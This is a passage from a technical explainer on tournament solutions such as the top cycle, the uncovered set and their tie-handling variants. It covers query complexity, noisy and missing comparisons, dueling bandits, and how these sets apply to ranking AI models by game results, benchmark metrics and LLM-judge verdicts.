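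A player can beat almost every other player and still be outside the top cycle. When 100 players are ranked with no upsets, player 2 beats 98 of the other 99 but loses to player 1, who is the Condorcet winner and therefore the only member of the top cycle.

An uncovered alternative, or king, may have won only once, if the opponent it beat also beat everybody else. In 2003, Ho and Chang defined a stricter notion, the *strong king*. K is a strong king if, for every W that beat K, there are more two-win chains from K to W than from W to K. Equivalently, nobody who beat K has a higher Copeland score than K. In the example, A and D are strong kings. D lost only to B and C, who have three wins each, as D does. B and C don't qualify because both lost to A, who has four. Ismaili Alaoui and Mande (2025) proved in *Hardness of Finding Kings and Strong Kings* that finding even one strong king takes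 order n² comparisons, with or without randomness, so the saving that is possible when any king will do disappears.

### With a quantum computer

On an ordinary computer, finding the top cycle takes as many comparisons in the worst case as finding the uncovered set. *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Arora and Kumar, 2026) shows that the two numbers differ on a quantum computer. A quantum computer can query many pairs in superposition, and Grover's search algorithm finds one marked item among N with about √N queries. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

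| Task | Ordinary computer | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a Condorcet winner, if there is one | n | √n |
| Find one uncovered alternative | n (randomized) | √n |
| Find the whole top cycle | n² | n |
| Find one strong king | n² | n<sup>3/2</sup> |
| Find one Copeland winner | n² | n<sup>3/2</sup> |
| Find the whole uncovered set | n² | between n<sup>3/2</sup> and n² |
| Find all Copeland winners | n² | n² |

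The algorithm for the top cycle first puts the alternatives in a line where each one beat the next, which takes order n log n comparisons. The top cycle is always the front part of this line, because otherwise an outsider would stand directly ahead of a member and so have beaten it, which no outsider can do. The top cycle ends at the first gap where no alternative behind the gap beat one ahead of it. For the six contestants, alphabetical order is such a line. D beat A and E beat B, so the top cycle extends at least to E. F beat none of the others, so the top cycle ends there. An ordinary computer may have to check a great many pairs to confirm that no alternative behind a gap beat one ahead of it, and quantum search speeds up this step.

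### When results are noisy

One game or one judge's opinion rarely settles which of two alternatives is better. Suppose X beats Y with some fixed probability, and the true tournament has an arrow from X to Y when that probability is above one half. The pair's *margin* is the distance between the probability and one half. We compare each pair m times and record whichever alternative won more often. We want to know how large m must be before we can trust the whole recorded tournament.

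Let Δ be the smallest margin of any pair. To misread a pair, the observed share of wins must be off by at least Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, puts the chance of this at no more than 2e<sup>−2mΔ²</sup> for m independent comparisons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance of misreading any majority is at most

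n(n − 1) · e<sup>−2mΔ²</sup>.

For six contestants, keeping this below 5% requires 2mΔ² to be at least ln 600, about 6.4.

| Win rate of the favourite in the closest pair | Comparisons per pair | Total for 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80 | 1,200 |
| 60% | 320 | 4,800 |
| 55% | 1,280 | 19,200 |
| 51% | 31,985 | 479,775 |

The number of comparisons needed per pair depends far more on the margin than on the number of alternatives. Halving the margin quadruples it, while going from 6 alternatives to 100 at a margin of 0.05 only raises it from 1,280 to 2,440. The number of pairs also grows, so 100 alternatives at that margin take about 12 million comparisons in total.

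These figures are conservative. The inequality counts errors in both directions, although only errors in one direction can reverse a result, and it would be loose even if it counted only those. If all fifteen pairs had a margin of exactly 0.05, a normal approximation suggests that about 740 comparisons per pair would be enough. However, the figures assume that verdicts are independent. A thousand verdicts from judges who share a bias give much less information than a thousand independent ones, and collecting more of them will not correct the bias.

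Comparing every pair equally often also wastes comparisons. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026), which is mainly about smoothed versions of the two sets, gives the bound for unequal numbers of comparisons, in which each pair contributes 2e<sup>−2mΔ²</sup> with its own m and Δ. If one pair out of fifteen is a 55–45 contest and the rest are 70–30, we can give the close pair 1,280 comparisons and the others 80 each. This takes 2,400 comparisons in total and gives the same guarantee as comparing every pair 1,280 times, which takes 19,200. However, we don't know in advance which pair is close.

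### What one wrong result does

The bound protects against an error in any result, but neither set needs every result to be correct. A single error can still change the top cycle. Suppose our only error in the six-contestant example is recording F as beating A. F then has a chain of wins to everybody through A, so the top cycle grows from five contestants to all six.

The mistake also adds E to the uncovered set, which becomes {A, B, C, D, E}. E did not play in the misrecorded game, but it beat F, and F now appears to have beaten A, which gives E the two-win chain to A that it lacked. F, the weakest contestant, stays out because D beat both F and A and so covers F.

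In this example, eleven of the fifteen possible single errors change the uncovered set and seven change the top cycle. By this measure the uncovered set is more fragile, despite the top cycle's long chains.

| Set | Errors that change nothing | Errors that add one contestant | Errors that remove one | Errors that leave only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncovered set | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

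All five errors that add a contestant to the top cycle wrongly credit F with a win. Four of the five don't change the uncovered set, but different results among the stronger contestants can alter the uncovered set without affecting the top cycle. The margin of victory measures this sensitivity to changed results for one contestant at a time. With many contestants, the top cycle can do much worse, as in the example of 100 players with a single upset.

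### Choosing the next pair

When some results matter more than others, and some pairs need far more comparisons than others, it helps to choose each comparison based on the results so far. Machine-learning researchers call this problem *dueling bandits*, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machines in an older problem about choosing which machine to play. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the field.

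A common approach is to keep an optimistic table of win rates. The entry for X against Y is the share of their comparisons that X has won so far, plus an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as the pair is compared more often. Suppose X has won 60 of 100 comparisons against Y and the allowance is 15 percentage points. The entry for X against Y is 75%, and the entry for Y against X is 55%. Both are above one half, so either could still be the true favourite. After 1,000 comparisons with the same share of wins, the allowance is about 5 points. Y's entry falls to 45%, so the algorithm can treat the pair as settled.

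Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *Dueling Bandits*, developed algorithms of this kind for the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set and other tournament solutions. The algorithms all use the optimistic table but differ in how they choose the next pair from it.

Excluding F from the top cycle requires establishing all five of its losses, because no outsider can beat a member. For the uncovered set, five results are enough to establish that A covers E: A's wins over E, B and F, D's win over E, and either A's win over C or C's win over E. Once those are secure, further comparisons between B and D, for example, don't help determine whether E belongs.

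Dueling-bandit algorithms usually aim for low *regret*, the total penalty for comparing poor alternatives. When there is a Condorcet winner, the penalty for each comparison is the winner's average margin over the two alternatives compared. It is zero only when the algorithm compares the winner with itself, which amounts to using the winner without exploring further. Ramamohan and colleagues measure regret relative to the chosen set, so that it also applies when there is no Condorcet winner.

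They prove that the regret after T comparisons grows only in proportion to log T. For K alternatives the bound is of order K² log T, since any pair may need its own comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore adds no more to the bound than going from one to a thousand. The bound also holds at every T, whereas methods that explore first and then commit need to know T in advance. In the paper's experiments, regret relative to each target set was also low.

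An algorithm can have low regret, however, without finding every member of the set. Once it is sure of one member, it can keep comparing that member with itself, adding no regret, and never learn which other alternatives belong. Minimizing regret is closer to finding one uncovered alternative than to finding them all, and anyone who needs the whole set should expect to make more comparisons.

Finding just one member of a set can take fewer comparisons. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) obtained regret of order K log T for Copeland winners, which belong to both sets, without restrictive assumptions about the win rates. They give one algorithm for small numbers of options and another for large numbers. Bounds like these describe performance when T is very large. Finding a Copeland winner may still require comparing a large share of the pairs first, even when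 every result is exact.

Some recent work returns to the case where a Condorcet winner exists, so the top cycle and the uncovered set both contain only that alternative. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies how many comparisons it takes to identify the winner. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) combines identifying the winner with keeping regret low. It arranges the alternatives in a knockout-style bracket, with byes to fill the empty places, and allows cycles among the other alternatives. A section of the bracket without the winner may therefore have no best alternative of its own, so the proof cannot assume that the strongest member of each section advances.

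## What happens when comparisons are tied or missing?

So far every pair of alternatives has had a winner. But an even number of voters can split equally, a chess game can end in a draw, and a league can stop before every pair has met.

Whether a pair is tied can depend on how we count indifferent voters. Miller gives an example with seven voters, of whom three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to X, and two are indifferent. X wins if we ignore the indifferent voters, but the pair is tied if a win requires more than half of all seven.

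A single tie among three alternatives can make the definitions disagree. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R, and P and R tie. We could choose P alone, since neither alternative beats it. But P doesn't beat R, so it isn't a Condorcet winner, and we could also argue for choosing more than one alternative.

### The Smith set and the Schwartz set

Without ties, the top cycle is both the smallest dominant set and the set of maximal alternatives under chains of wins. With ties, these two sets can differ.

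- The *Smith set*, or GETCHA, is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Equivalently, its members reach every other alternative through a chain in which each step is a win or a tie.
- The *Schwartz set*, or GOCHA, counts only wins. An alternative belongs if it can reach, through a chain of wins, everyone who can reach it that way.

In the example, the Smith set is {P, Q, R}. P did not beat R, so the set must include R as well as P, and it must then include Q, who beat R. The Schwartz set is {P}, because P reaches Q and R through wins and neither reaches P.

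The Schwartz set always lies inside the Smith set, so it can narrow the choice further, but removing an unchosen alternative can change it. If Q, which was not chosen, withdraws, only the tie between P and R is left, and the Schwartz set grows from {P} to {P, R}. The Smith set is stable, like the top cycle, so removing unchosen alternatives never changes it.

The Schwartz set can be much smaller than the Smith set. If A and D had drawn their game in the six-contestant example, A would be the only unbeaten contestant and the only member of the Schwartz set, but the Smith set would still be {A, B, C, D, E}.

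Both sets also have uses outside voting. *Characterization of Electre I choice procedures* (2020) links them to Electre I, a method for choosing between options judged on several criteria.

### Four kinds of covering

With ties, the definitions of covering are no longer equivalent. Four versions matter most here, and all of them require X to beat Y and meet a further condition for X to cover Y.

| Version | Further condition for X to cover Y | Two-step chains that count |
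|---|---|---|
| Gillies | Everyone who beats X also beats Y | A win or tie, then a win |
| Bordes | X beats everyone that Y beats | A win, then a win or tie |
| McKelvey | Both of the above | At least one of the steps is a win |
| Deep | Everyone who beats or ties X beats Y | Any two wins or ties |

The last column adapts the two-win theorem. An alternative is uncovered if it reaches every other alternative, either by beating or tying it directly or through a chain of the kind shown.

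In the example with P, Q and R, P covers Q in Gillies's sense because nobody beat P. Q doesn't cover R, because P beat Q but only tied with R. The Gillies uncovered set is therefore {P, R}. In Bordes's sense, Q covers R because R beat nobody, but P doesn't cover Q, because Q beat R and P did not. The Bordes uncovered set is therefore {P, Q}. No option covers another in both senses, so the McKelvey set contains all three, and so does the deep set.

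Suppose a fourth alternative, S, lost to P and tied with Q and R. The last two versions then give different results. P covers S in McKelvey's sense, because no alternative beat P and S did not beat any. P does not deeply cover S, because R tied with P but did not beat S.

| Set | P, Q and R | P, Q, R and S | Six contestants, with A and D drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | P | P | A |
| Smith | P, Q, R | P, Q, R, S | A, B, C, D, E |
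| Gillies uncovered | P, R | P, R | A, D |
| Bordes uncovered | P, Q | P, Q | A, B, C |
| McKelvey uncovered | P, Q, R | P, Q, R | A, B, C, D |
| Deep uncovered | P, Q, R | P, Q, R, S | A, B, C, D |

Duggan proves that the Gillies and Bordes sets always lie inside the McKelvey set, which lies inside the deep set, which lies inside the Smith set. The Schwartz set need not contain any of these four uncovered sets, as the table shows, so the uncovered set is guaranteed to refine the top cycle only if the top cycle is defined as the Smith set.

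The Gillies and Bordes sets can have no members in common. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. There are three more alternatives: p beats P but loses to R, q beats Q but loses to P, and r beats R but loses to Q. All other pairs are tied. The Gillies set is {p, q, r} and the Bordes set is {P, Q, R}. Each capital has two wins and two losses, and each small letter has one win, one loss and three ties. Gillies's version compares losses, which favours alternatives with many ties, while Bordes's compares wins. I can see no general reason to care about only one of these, which counts in favour of McKelvey's version.

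Miller calls McKelvey's definition the most authoritative, but notes that several writers cite it and then state one of the other two. His own attempt to extend covering to ties was misprinted in 1980, and the published correction left out the set-inclusion symbols. The choice of definition can greatly change the uncovered set. Miller reports Elizabeth Penn's result for a game in which players vote on how to divide a dollar. The Gillies and McKelvey sets contain every division that gives out the whole dollar, while the Bordes set contains only those that also give something to more than half the players.

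In the policy space discussed earlier, ties are less of a problem if the number of voters is odd. The positions tied with a proposal then form only thin boundaries between those that beat it and those that lose to it, and Duggan gives conditions under which the Gillies, Bordes and McKelvey versions coincide. With an even number of voters, tied positions typically fill whole regions.

Ties are also common when people vote on who gets what, since anyone who receives the same thing under two proposals is indifferent between them. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (Brandt, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the assignment of houses to people, one each. For five people, which allows 120 possible assignments, Brandt, Chen and colleagues checked every combination of preferences, up to symmetry. The most common size of the uncovered set was two under all three versions they compared (Gillies, Bordes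 and McKelvey). Bordes's version was almost indistinguishable from McKelvey's. Gillies's chose the fewest assignments on average, partly because many of these problems have an unbeaten assignment, which covers everything it beats in Gillies's sense, just as A does when it draws with D.

The Smith set did much worse. With five or more people, it always contains either one or two assignments or all but at most two. In an example with seven people, it includes an assignment that gives many people the house they like least.

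### Breaking the ties in every possible way

We can extend each rule to handle ties by applying it under every possible way of breaking them and collecting everything it chooses at least once. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Extending Tournament Solutions*, call this the *conservative extension* of the rule.

Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R, and P and R tie. Breaking the tie in P's favour makes P the Condorcet winner, and breaking it in R's favour creates a cycle of three. The conservative extensions of the top cycle and the uncovered set are therefore both {P, Q, R}.

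The conservative extension of the top cycle is the Smith set, and that of the uncovered set is the deep uncovered set. Any alternative chosen after we break the ties belongs to the corresponding set, because a chain of wins after the ties are broken was a chain of wins or ties before. To prove the converse, we have to break the ties so that a given member X of the set is still chosen.

- If X is in the Smith set, take a shortest chain of wins or ties from X to each other alternative, choosing the chains so that together they form a tree. Each tie in the tree points away from X, so we can break all of them in that direction without a conflict. X then reaches everyone through wins.
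- If X is in the deep uncovered set, break all of X's ties in its favour. Everyone it still doesn't beat must have beaten it, and must have lost to or tied with something that X now beats. Break those ties in favour of the alternatives that X beats, and X reaches everyone within two wins.

Brandt and colleagues prove that the conservative extension inherits monotonicity, stability and composition-consistency from the original rule. A cruder extension, which chooses everybody whenever there is a tie, can choose others alongside a Condorcet winner. The conservative extension chooses the Condorcet winner alone, because it wins however we break the ties among the others.

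However, the deep uncovered set may include an alternative even though every voter prefers a particular other one, which the uncovered set never does when there are no ties. Suppose one voter ranks R first, then P, then Q, and another ranks P first, then Q, then R. Both prefer P to Q, and R ties with each of them. Q belongs to the deep uncovered set because breaking the ties so that Q beats R and R beats P creates a cycle. McKelvey's version always excludes such alternatives, including Q here, because if every voter prefers X to Y, then X beats Y, anything that beats X beats Y, and X beats anything that Y beats.

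One reason to use the deep set is that another ballot might still arrive. When an even number of voters all have strict rankings, every margin is even, so one more strict ballot would break every tie and reverse no result. Every alternative in the resulting uncovered set would already be in the deep set. In the example, a third voter who ranked Q, R, P would bring Q into the uncovered set, but then not every voter would prefer P to Q. If the vote is final, this seems a weak reason to keep Q, and I would use McKelvey's version.

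With ties, there may also be more than one maximal lottery. When P beats Q, Q beats R, and P and R tie, any mix of P and R that gives P at least half the probability never loses on average. The usual replacement for the bipartisan set is the *essential set*, which contains every alternative that has positive probability in some maximal lottery, here P and R.

### Results that have not come in

A missing result is like a tie in that either alternative might come out ahead. Unlike with a tie, however, it makes sense to consider every way of filling it in, because one of them will turn out to be right. A *possible winner* is an alternative that the rule would choose under at least one way of filling in the missing results, and a *necessary winner* is one it would choose under all of them. The possible winners are therefore the alternatives that the conservative extension would choose if we treated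 missing results as ties. We can also treat a result as missing if we have compared the pair too few times to trust it.

Suppose we know two of the three results among P, Q and R. The top cycle and the uncovered set agree in all three possible cases.

| Known results | What the missing result could do | Possible winners | Necessary winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| P beat Q, P beat R | Nothing, since P has won both its games | P | P |
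| P beat Q, Q beat R | Make P the only winner or create a cycle of three | P, Q, R | P |
| P beat Q, R beat Q | Decide whether P or R wins | P, R | None |

In the second case, one game decides whether the set has one member or three. In the last case, there will certainly be a single winner, but no one is yet guaranteed to be that winner.

There are 2<sup>k</sup> ways to fill in k missing results, more than a million for k = 20, but we don't have to try them all. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2015) report in *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments* that we can find possible and necessary winners in polynomial time for both the top cycle and the uncovered set. We can find possible winners with the procedure that broke ties in X's favour, and finding necessary winners is even simpler.

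- X is sure of a place in the top cycle exactly when the known wins already connect it to everyone. If they don't, let everyone X can reach lose all their missing games against those it can't. X then never reaches the others.
- X is sure of a place in the uncovered set exactly when the known wins already connect it to everyone within two steps. If they don't connect it to some Y, let Y win all its missing games. Y then beats X and everyone that X is known to have beaten. If X also loses its own missing games, Y covers it.

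If A and D had not yet played, the possible members of the uncovered set would be A, B, C and D, and only A would be certain to belong. A beat B, who beat D, so A would reach D even if it lost to D. B, C and D could belong only if D beat A, because nobody else has beaten A.

Duggan's *shallow uncovered set*, which is contained in all the other versions, consists of the alternatives that can reach every other alternative through a chain of at most two wins, where ties don't count as wins. If we treat missing results as ties, the shallow set therefore contains exactly the necessary winners, and the deep set contains exactly the possible winners. The shallow set can therefore be empty, for example when there are only two alternatives and they tie.

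Determining which groups of winners are possible is harder. Aziz and colleagues show that we can efficiently check whether a given group could be the top cycle, but that the same question for the uncovered set is NP-complete. For the bipartisan set, there is no efficient way to find even the possible or necessary winners unless P = NP.

These methods assume that every missing result could go either way, independently of the others. That is reasonable for games still to be played, but not always for ballots. Aziz and colleagues give an example with three voters. The first ranks P, Q, R, the second ranks R, Q, P, and the third has said only that P is better than Q. The first two cancel out, so the third voter decides every result, and P beats Q. If the other two results were independent, Q could beat R and R could beat P, which would put Q in a cycle with P and R. But the third voter would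 then have to prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, which no ranking allows, so the winner must be P or R.

Ignoring the ballots can therefore add possible winners and remove necessary ones, but never the reverse. It is also much faster, since finding the possible members of the top cycle from partial ballots is computationally hard.

### The fewest results that prove membership

If the known results make A a necessary winner, we can ask which of them we need. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) defines a *minimal support* as a set of results that guarantees that an alternative wins, whatever the other results are, and that no longer does so if any result in the set is removed.

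In the six-contestant example, five of the fifteen results are enough to show that A is in the uncovered set:

- A beat B, C, E and F.
- B beat D.

A therefore reaches everyone except D directly, and reaches D through B. The other ten results, including D's win over A, don't matter. C's win over D would work just as well as B's. The same five results show that A is in the top cycle.

E is in the top cycle only, and its support also has five results: E beat B and F, B beat C and D, and D beat A. The chain from E to A has three wins, so this support works for the top cycle but not for the uncovered set.

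Both supports have five results because, as Contet and colleagues prove, every minimal support for either set has exactly m − 1 results when there are m alternatives. Each alternative other than the winner must have at least one loss in the support, because otherwise it might have won all its games and be the Condorcet winner. One loss is enough, because the support needs only a single chain of wins from the winner to each alternative. The results therefore form a tree that starts at the winner. For the uncovered set, no branch is longer than two wins.

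An ordinary shortest-path search finds a support in a number of steps proportional to the number of results. For 100 alternatives, a support contains 99 of the 4,950 results. Checking membership from a support therefore takes far less work than finding the whole set, which can take thousands of comparisons. Supports can also be used when only some pairs of AI models have been compared.

We can't rank the members of a set by the size of their supports, as we can by margin of victory, because all supports have the same size. E, for example, needs no more results than A to justify its place in the top cycle. The supports do differ in the length of their chains, and Contet and colleagues suggest presenting the one with the shortest chains, with a line of text for each chain. They have not yet tested whether voters find these explanations useful.

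Other rules can require much more evidence. A Copeland winner that has w wins but isn't a Condorcet winner needs a support of (m − 1)(m − 1 − w) results. For A this is again five, but if the Copeland winner among 100 players had won 60 games, it would be 3,861. For a version of the uncovered set that uses the sizes of majorities, finding the smallest support is NP-complete.

A support shows why an alternative is in a set, but we may also want to show why an alternative is excluded. Excluding Y from the uncovered set also takes m − 1 results. To show that X covers Y, we need X's win over Y and, for each other alternative, either X's win over it or its win over Y. Excluding Y from the top cycle can take far more results, because we must show that every member of some group beats every alternative outside the group, including Y.

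## Do the two sets work for comparing AI models and agents?

When one AI model beats every other, both sets contain that model alone, and a leaderboard that puts it first already gives the same answer. The sets matter for AI evaluation only if the comparisons contain cycles at the top. Researchers have looked for cycles in games between models, in benchmark scores and in the verdicts of AI judges, and have found none in some cases and many in others.

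### Where cycles turn up

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, report results from a platform where language models play games against each other. In one game, Werewolf, two of the eight players secretly work to eliminate the other six, who try to identify them through discussion. The researchers counted a win for one model over another whenever it got the better result in the same game. Over 31,472 games, eight models formed a ranking with no cycles. Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat each of the other seven, so it is the only member of each set.

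Poker also produced a Condorcet winner. Each of ten models played 20,000 hands against every other model, and GPT-5.2 won more than half of its matches against each opponent. But which model "beats" another can depend on whether we count matches or chips. Grok 4 won the third-most chips per hand but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, even though it lost by far the most chips overall.

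Cycles are much easier to find when the voters are metrics that measure different qualities. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses scores for 23 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Each metric ranks the models on each subject, and one model beats another on a subject if more metrics rank it higher than rank it lower. Here are three of the models on formal logic.

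| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Treating accuracy, time, and length as voters produces Condorcet's paradox among three models. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

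A language model can also make the comparisons by judging which of two answers is better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, to compare models' answers to the same instructions. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents.

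| Study | What counts as a win | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, 8 models | More often getting the better result in the same Werewolf game | None |
| Gordienko and colleagues, up to 23 models | Leading on more metrics in one exam subject | In 51 of 57 subjects |
| Xu and colleagues, 3 models at a time | The judge's preference on one instruction | On 4–8% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo, 21–23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo |
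| Xu and colleagues, 20 models | GPT-4-Turbo's average preference over all instructions | None |
| Gupta and Kumar, 8 summaries | The judge's preference on one document | In 0.8–4.1% of trios judged for coherence |

### Which of these cycles are noise?

Cycles that arise by chance should disappear with more data, while real ones should remain. The cycles in the Werewolf results behaved like chance cycles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 games and found about two cycles per sample on average. In samples as large as the full dataset, the average was 0.047. The closest pairs were in the middle of the ranking, where the order of second, third and fourth place was uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro Preview still beat all seven opponents in at least 95% of the full-size samples, so the few remaining cycles almost never affected either set.

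GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles look like noise too. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of cases, and GPT-3.5-Turbo produced one in 21–23%. Xu and colleagues found that on over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts depended on which answer came first. GPT-4-Turbo was steadier. Its cycles were most common among models of similar quality, and they vanished when the researchers averaged over instructions and showed each pair in both orders. Some cycles occurred on instructions where the order of the answers made no difference, so order does not explain all of them. Perhaps the judge applied different standards to different pairs. Both judges are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

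Gupta and Kumar describe their cycles as "sparse noise" in one place and write that the pattern "is not random noise" in another, and they have a reason for each. Between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality judged. Eight summaries make 56 trios, so many documents can have a cycle even when few trios are cycles. For coherence, 0.8% of the steadiest judge's trios were cycles. If these were scattered at random, about 36% of documents would have one, and 33% did. For the least steady judge, the rate was 4.1%. Random scattering would affect about 90% of documents, but only 50% had a cycle, so this judge's cycles were concentrated in fewer documents.

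Cycles can be concentrated in certain documents and still be noise, because verdicts are close to random when a document's summaries are hard to tell apart. One stray verdict can also create several cycles. If the last of eight summaries beats the first and every other verdict fits the ranking, that one result produces six cycles of three. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones.

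Asking more questions would not remove the cycle in the formal logic exam scores, because accuracy, speed and brevity favour different models. It is less clear whether the cycle matters, because GPT-3.5's answers were 0.17 bytes shorter than GPT-4's on average, and that difference counts as much as a 25-point lead in accuracy.

The figure of 51 subjects out of 57 also overstates how common cycles are. A subject counted if any three of six metrics gave a cycle among any three models, so each subject had up to 35,420 chances to count. Gordienko and colleagues also tested nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, metrics and a small group of models. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent when all three metrics measured accuracy, and was consistent in about 81% of combinations when one measured accuracy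 and two measured efficiency.

They recommend reporting the ranking if there is one, and otherwise looking for a model that beats every other (a Condorcet winner). If there is neither, they recommend the top cycle as a shortlist. They tried this on seven classification methods, compared on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. There was a complete ranking on 40 datasets and only a Condorcet winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the top cycle excluded at least one method.

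This is some of the best evidence that the top cycle can be useful in evaluation, but with three metrics as voters I would shortlist the uncovered set instead. The top cycle can include an alternative even when every voter prefers another one to it. Here, the shortlist could include a method that is less accurate, slower to train and slower to use than another on the list.

### How Soft Tournament Equilibrium works

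Both sets depend only on who won each pair, so they can change abruptly when a win rate moves from 50.1% to 49.9%. This makes it hard to train a neural network to predict them, because training relies on small changes in the network's estimates to produce small changes in the result. Alqithami's method, Soft Tournament Equilibrium, replaces each yes-or-no step in the definitions with a number between 0 and 1.

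1. Estimate the probability P<sub>XY</sub> that X beats Y for each pair, either from past results or with a neural network.
2. Turn each probability into a *smoothed win*, W<sub>XY</sub> = σ((P<sub>XY</sub> − ½)/τ). The number τ, called the temperature, controls the blurring. At τ = 0.035, the value in most of the tests, a 70% chance becomes 0.997, a 55% chance becomes 0.81 and a 51% chance becomes 0.57.
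3. For the top cycle, treat each chain of wins as only as strong as its weakest smoothed win. X's reach to Y is the strength of the strongest chain between them, and X's score is its reach to whichever opponent is hardest to reach.
4. For the uncovered set, measure how nearly Y covers X by multiplying W<sub>YX</sub> by the smallest value, over all other alternatives Z, of 1 − W<sub>XZ</sub>(1 − W<sub>YZ</sub>). That value is close to zero if X beats some Z that Y does not, which is exactly what prevents covering. X's score is 1 minus the highest degree to which anyone covers it.

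The method also uses smoothed versions of "smallest" and "largest", so that every pair has some influence on the result.

Suppose every probability is ½. Each smoothed win is then ½, and each value in step 4 is 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾. The smoothed minimum of equal numbers is that number, so each alternative covers every other to the degree ½ × ¾ = 3/8. Every alternative therefore has an uncovered-set score of 5/8, regardless of how many alternatives there are.

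The score is not a probability of belonging to the set. If coin tosses decided the results, an alternative's chance of being uncovered would be ½ in a field of three and nearly 1 in a field of 50, but the score is 5/8 in both cases. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, promised "a calibrated membership score", meaning that about 80% of the alternatives with a score of 0.8 should belong to the set. The later version does not claim that the scores are calibrated.

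The six-contestant example shows what happens between the extremes. Suppose the winner of each game was the favourite, and the favourite's chance of winning was the same in every game. The table uses exact minima and maxima. Smoothing them too would change the scores by at most about 0.06.

| Favourite's chance in every game | Score of A, B, C and D | Score of E and F |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
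| 60% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 55% | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 51% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.63 |

With clear favourites, the scores reproduce the uncovered set. As the games get closer, the two groups' scores converge to 5/8, which is reasonable because a tiny margin is weak evidence that A covers E.

When margins differ, however, the scores can put contestants in the wrong order. Alqithami proves that this can happen for the uncovered set even when all the probabilities are known exactly. For instance, suppose A beats E, C beats D and E, and D beats A, all by 51–49, and every other game is 90–10. E is outside the uncovered set because A covers it, but only narrowly, so E scores about 0.43. C is in the set only because it beats D and D beats A, both narrowly, so C scores about 0.33, which is lower than E's score.

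### How large the errors can be

Smoothing the wins introduces some error, but a low enough temperature makes it negligible, because if every pair is at least Δ away from one half, each smoothed win is within e<sup>−Δ/τ</sup> of 0 or 1. The smoothed minima and maxima add further errors. Scores for the uncovered set need only two rounds of these, but the top cycle needs more rounds as chains get longer, and the errors build up. On artificial tournaments with long chains, the average error in the top-cycle scores, which range from 0 to 1, rose from 0.218 with 8 alternatives to 0.847 with 96, which makes the scores almost useless. This is a serious weakness because long chains are the main reason the top cycle differs from the uncovered set.

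The estimated probabilities may also be wrong. If each is within e of the truth, the top-cycle scores move by at most e/(4τ) and the uncovered-set scores by at most 3e/(4τ). At τ = 0.035, an error of one percentage point can shift a top-cycle score by up to 0.07 and an uncovered-set score by up to 0.21. The k highest-scoring alternatives are guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap between the lowest score included and the highest score left out is more than twice this shift, or 0.43 for the uncovered set. By the sample-size bound for noisy results, measuring all fifteen pairs of six contestants to within one percentage point takes about 32,000 comparisons per pair.

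A higher temperature makes the scores less sensitive to such errors, but it blurs the difference between a win and a loss. Alqithami leaves open how to set it.

### How it did in tests

The first version of the paper only proposed tests. The later version reports several, with mixed results.

In the main experiments, Alqithami trained neural networks on artificial tournaments with 12 alternatives and tested them on larger ones. The baselines were two networks that learned to predict membership in the uncovered set directly, without using the definition of covering. Every system had 220 seconds for training and tuning. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of selected alternatives that are in the set and the share of the set's members that were selected. A perfect answer scores 1. The figures below cover tournaments with 24 alternatives in which the uncovered set had more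 than one member but did not include every alternative.

| Version of the method | Its F1 | F1 of the direct predictors | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects by smoothed score | 0.6281 | 0.6414 and 0.6416 | not compared here |
| Trains with smoothed scores, then applies the exact covering rule | 0.6676 | 0.6327 and 0.6292 | 1.16%, against 2.02% and 2.53% |

Selecting by smoothed score showed no advantage, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so it does not show that the method is worse. The other version did better in all twelve batches of tournaments, which is solid evidence of a gain. But it drops the smoothed scores at the end and applies the ordinary definition to the predicted results. It also hardly ever found the exact set and chose too many alternatives, selecting 26 of 48 on average when the true sets had about 13.

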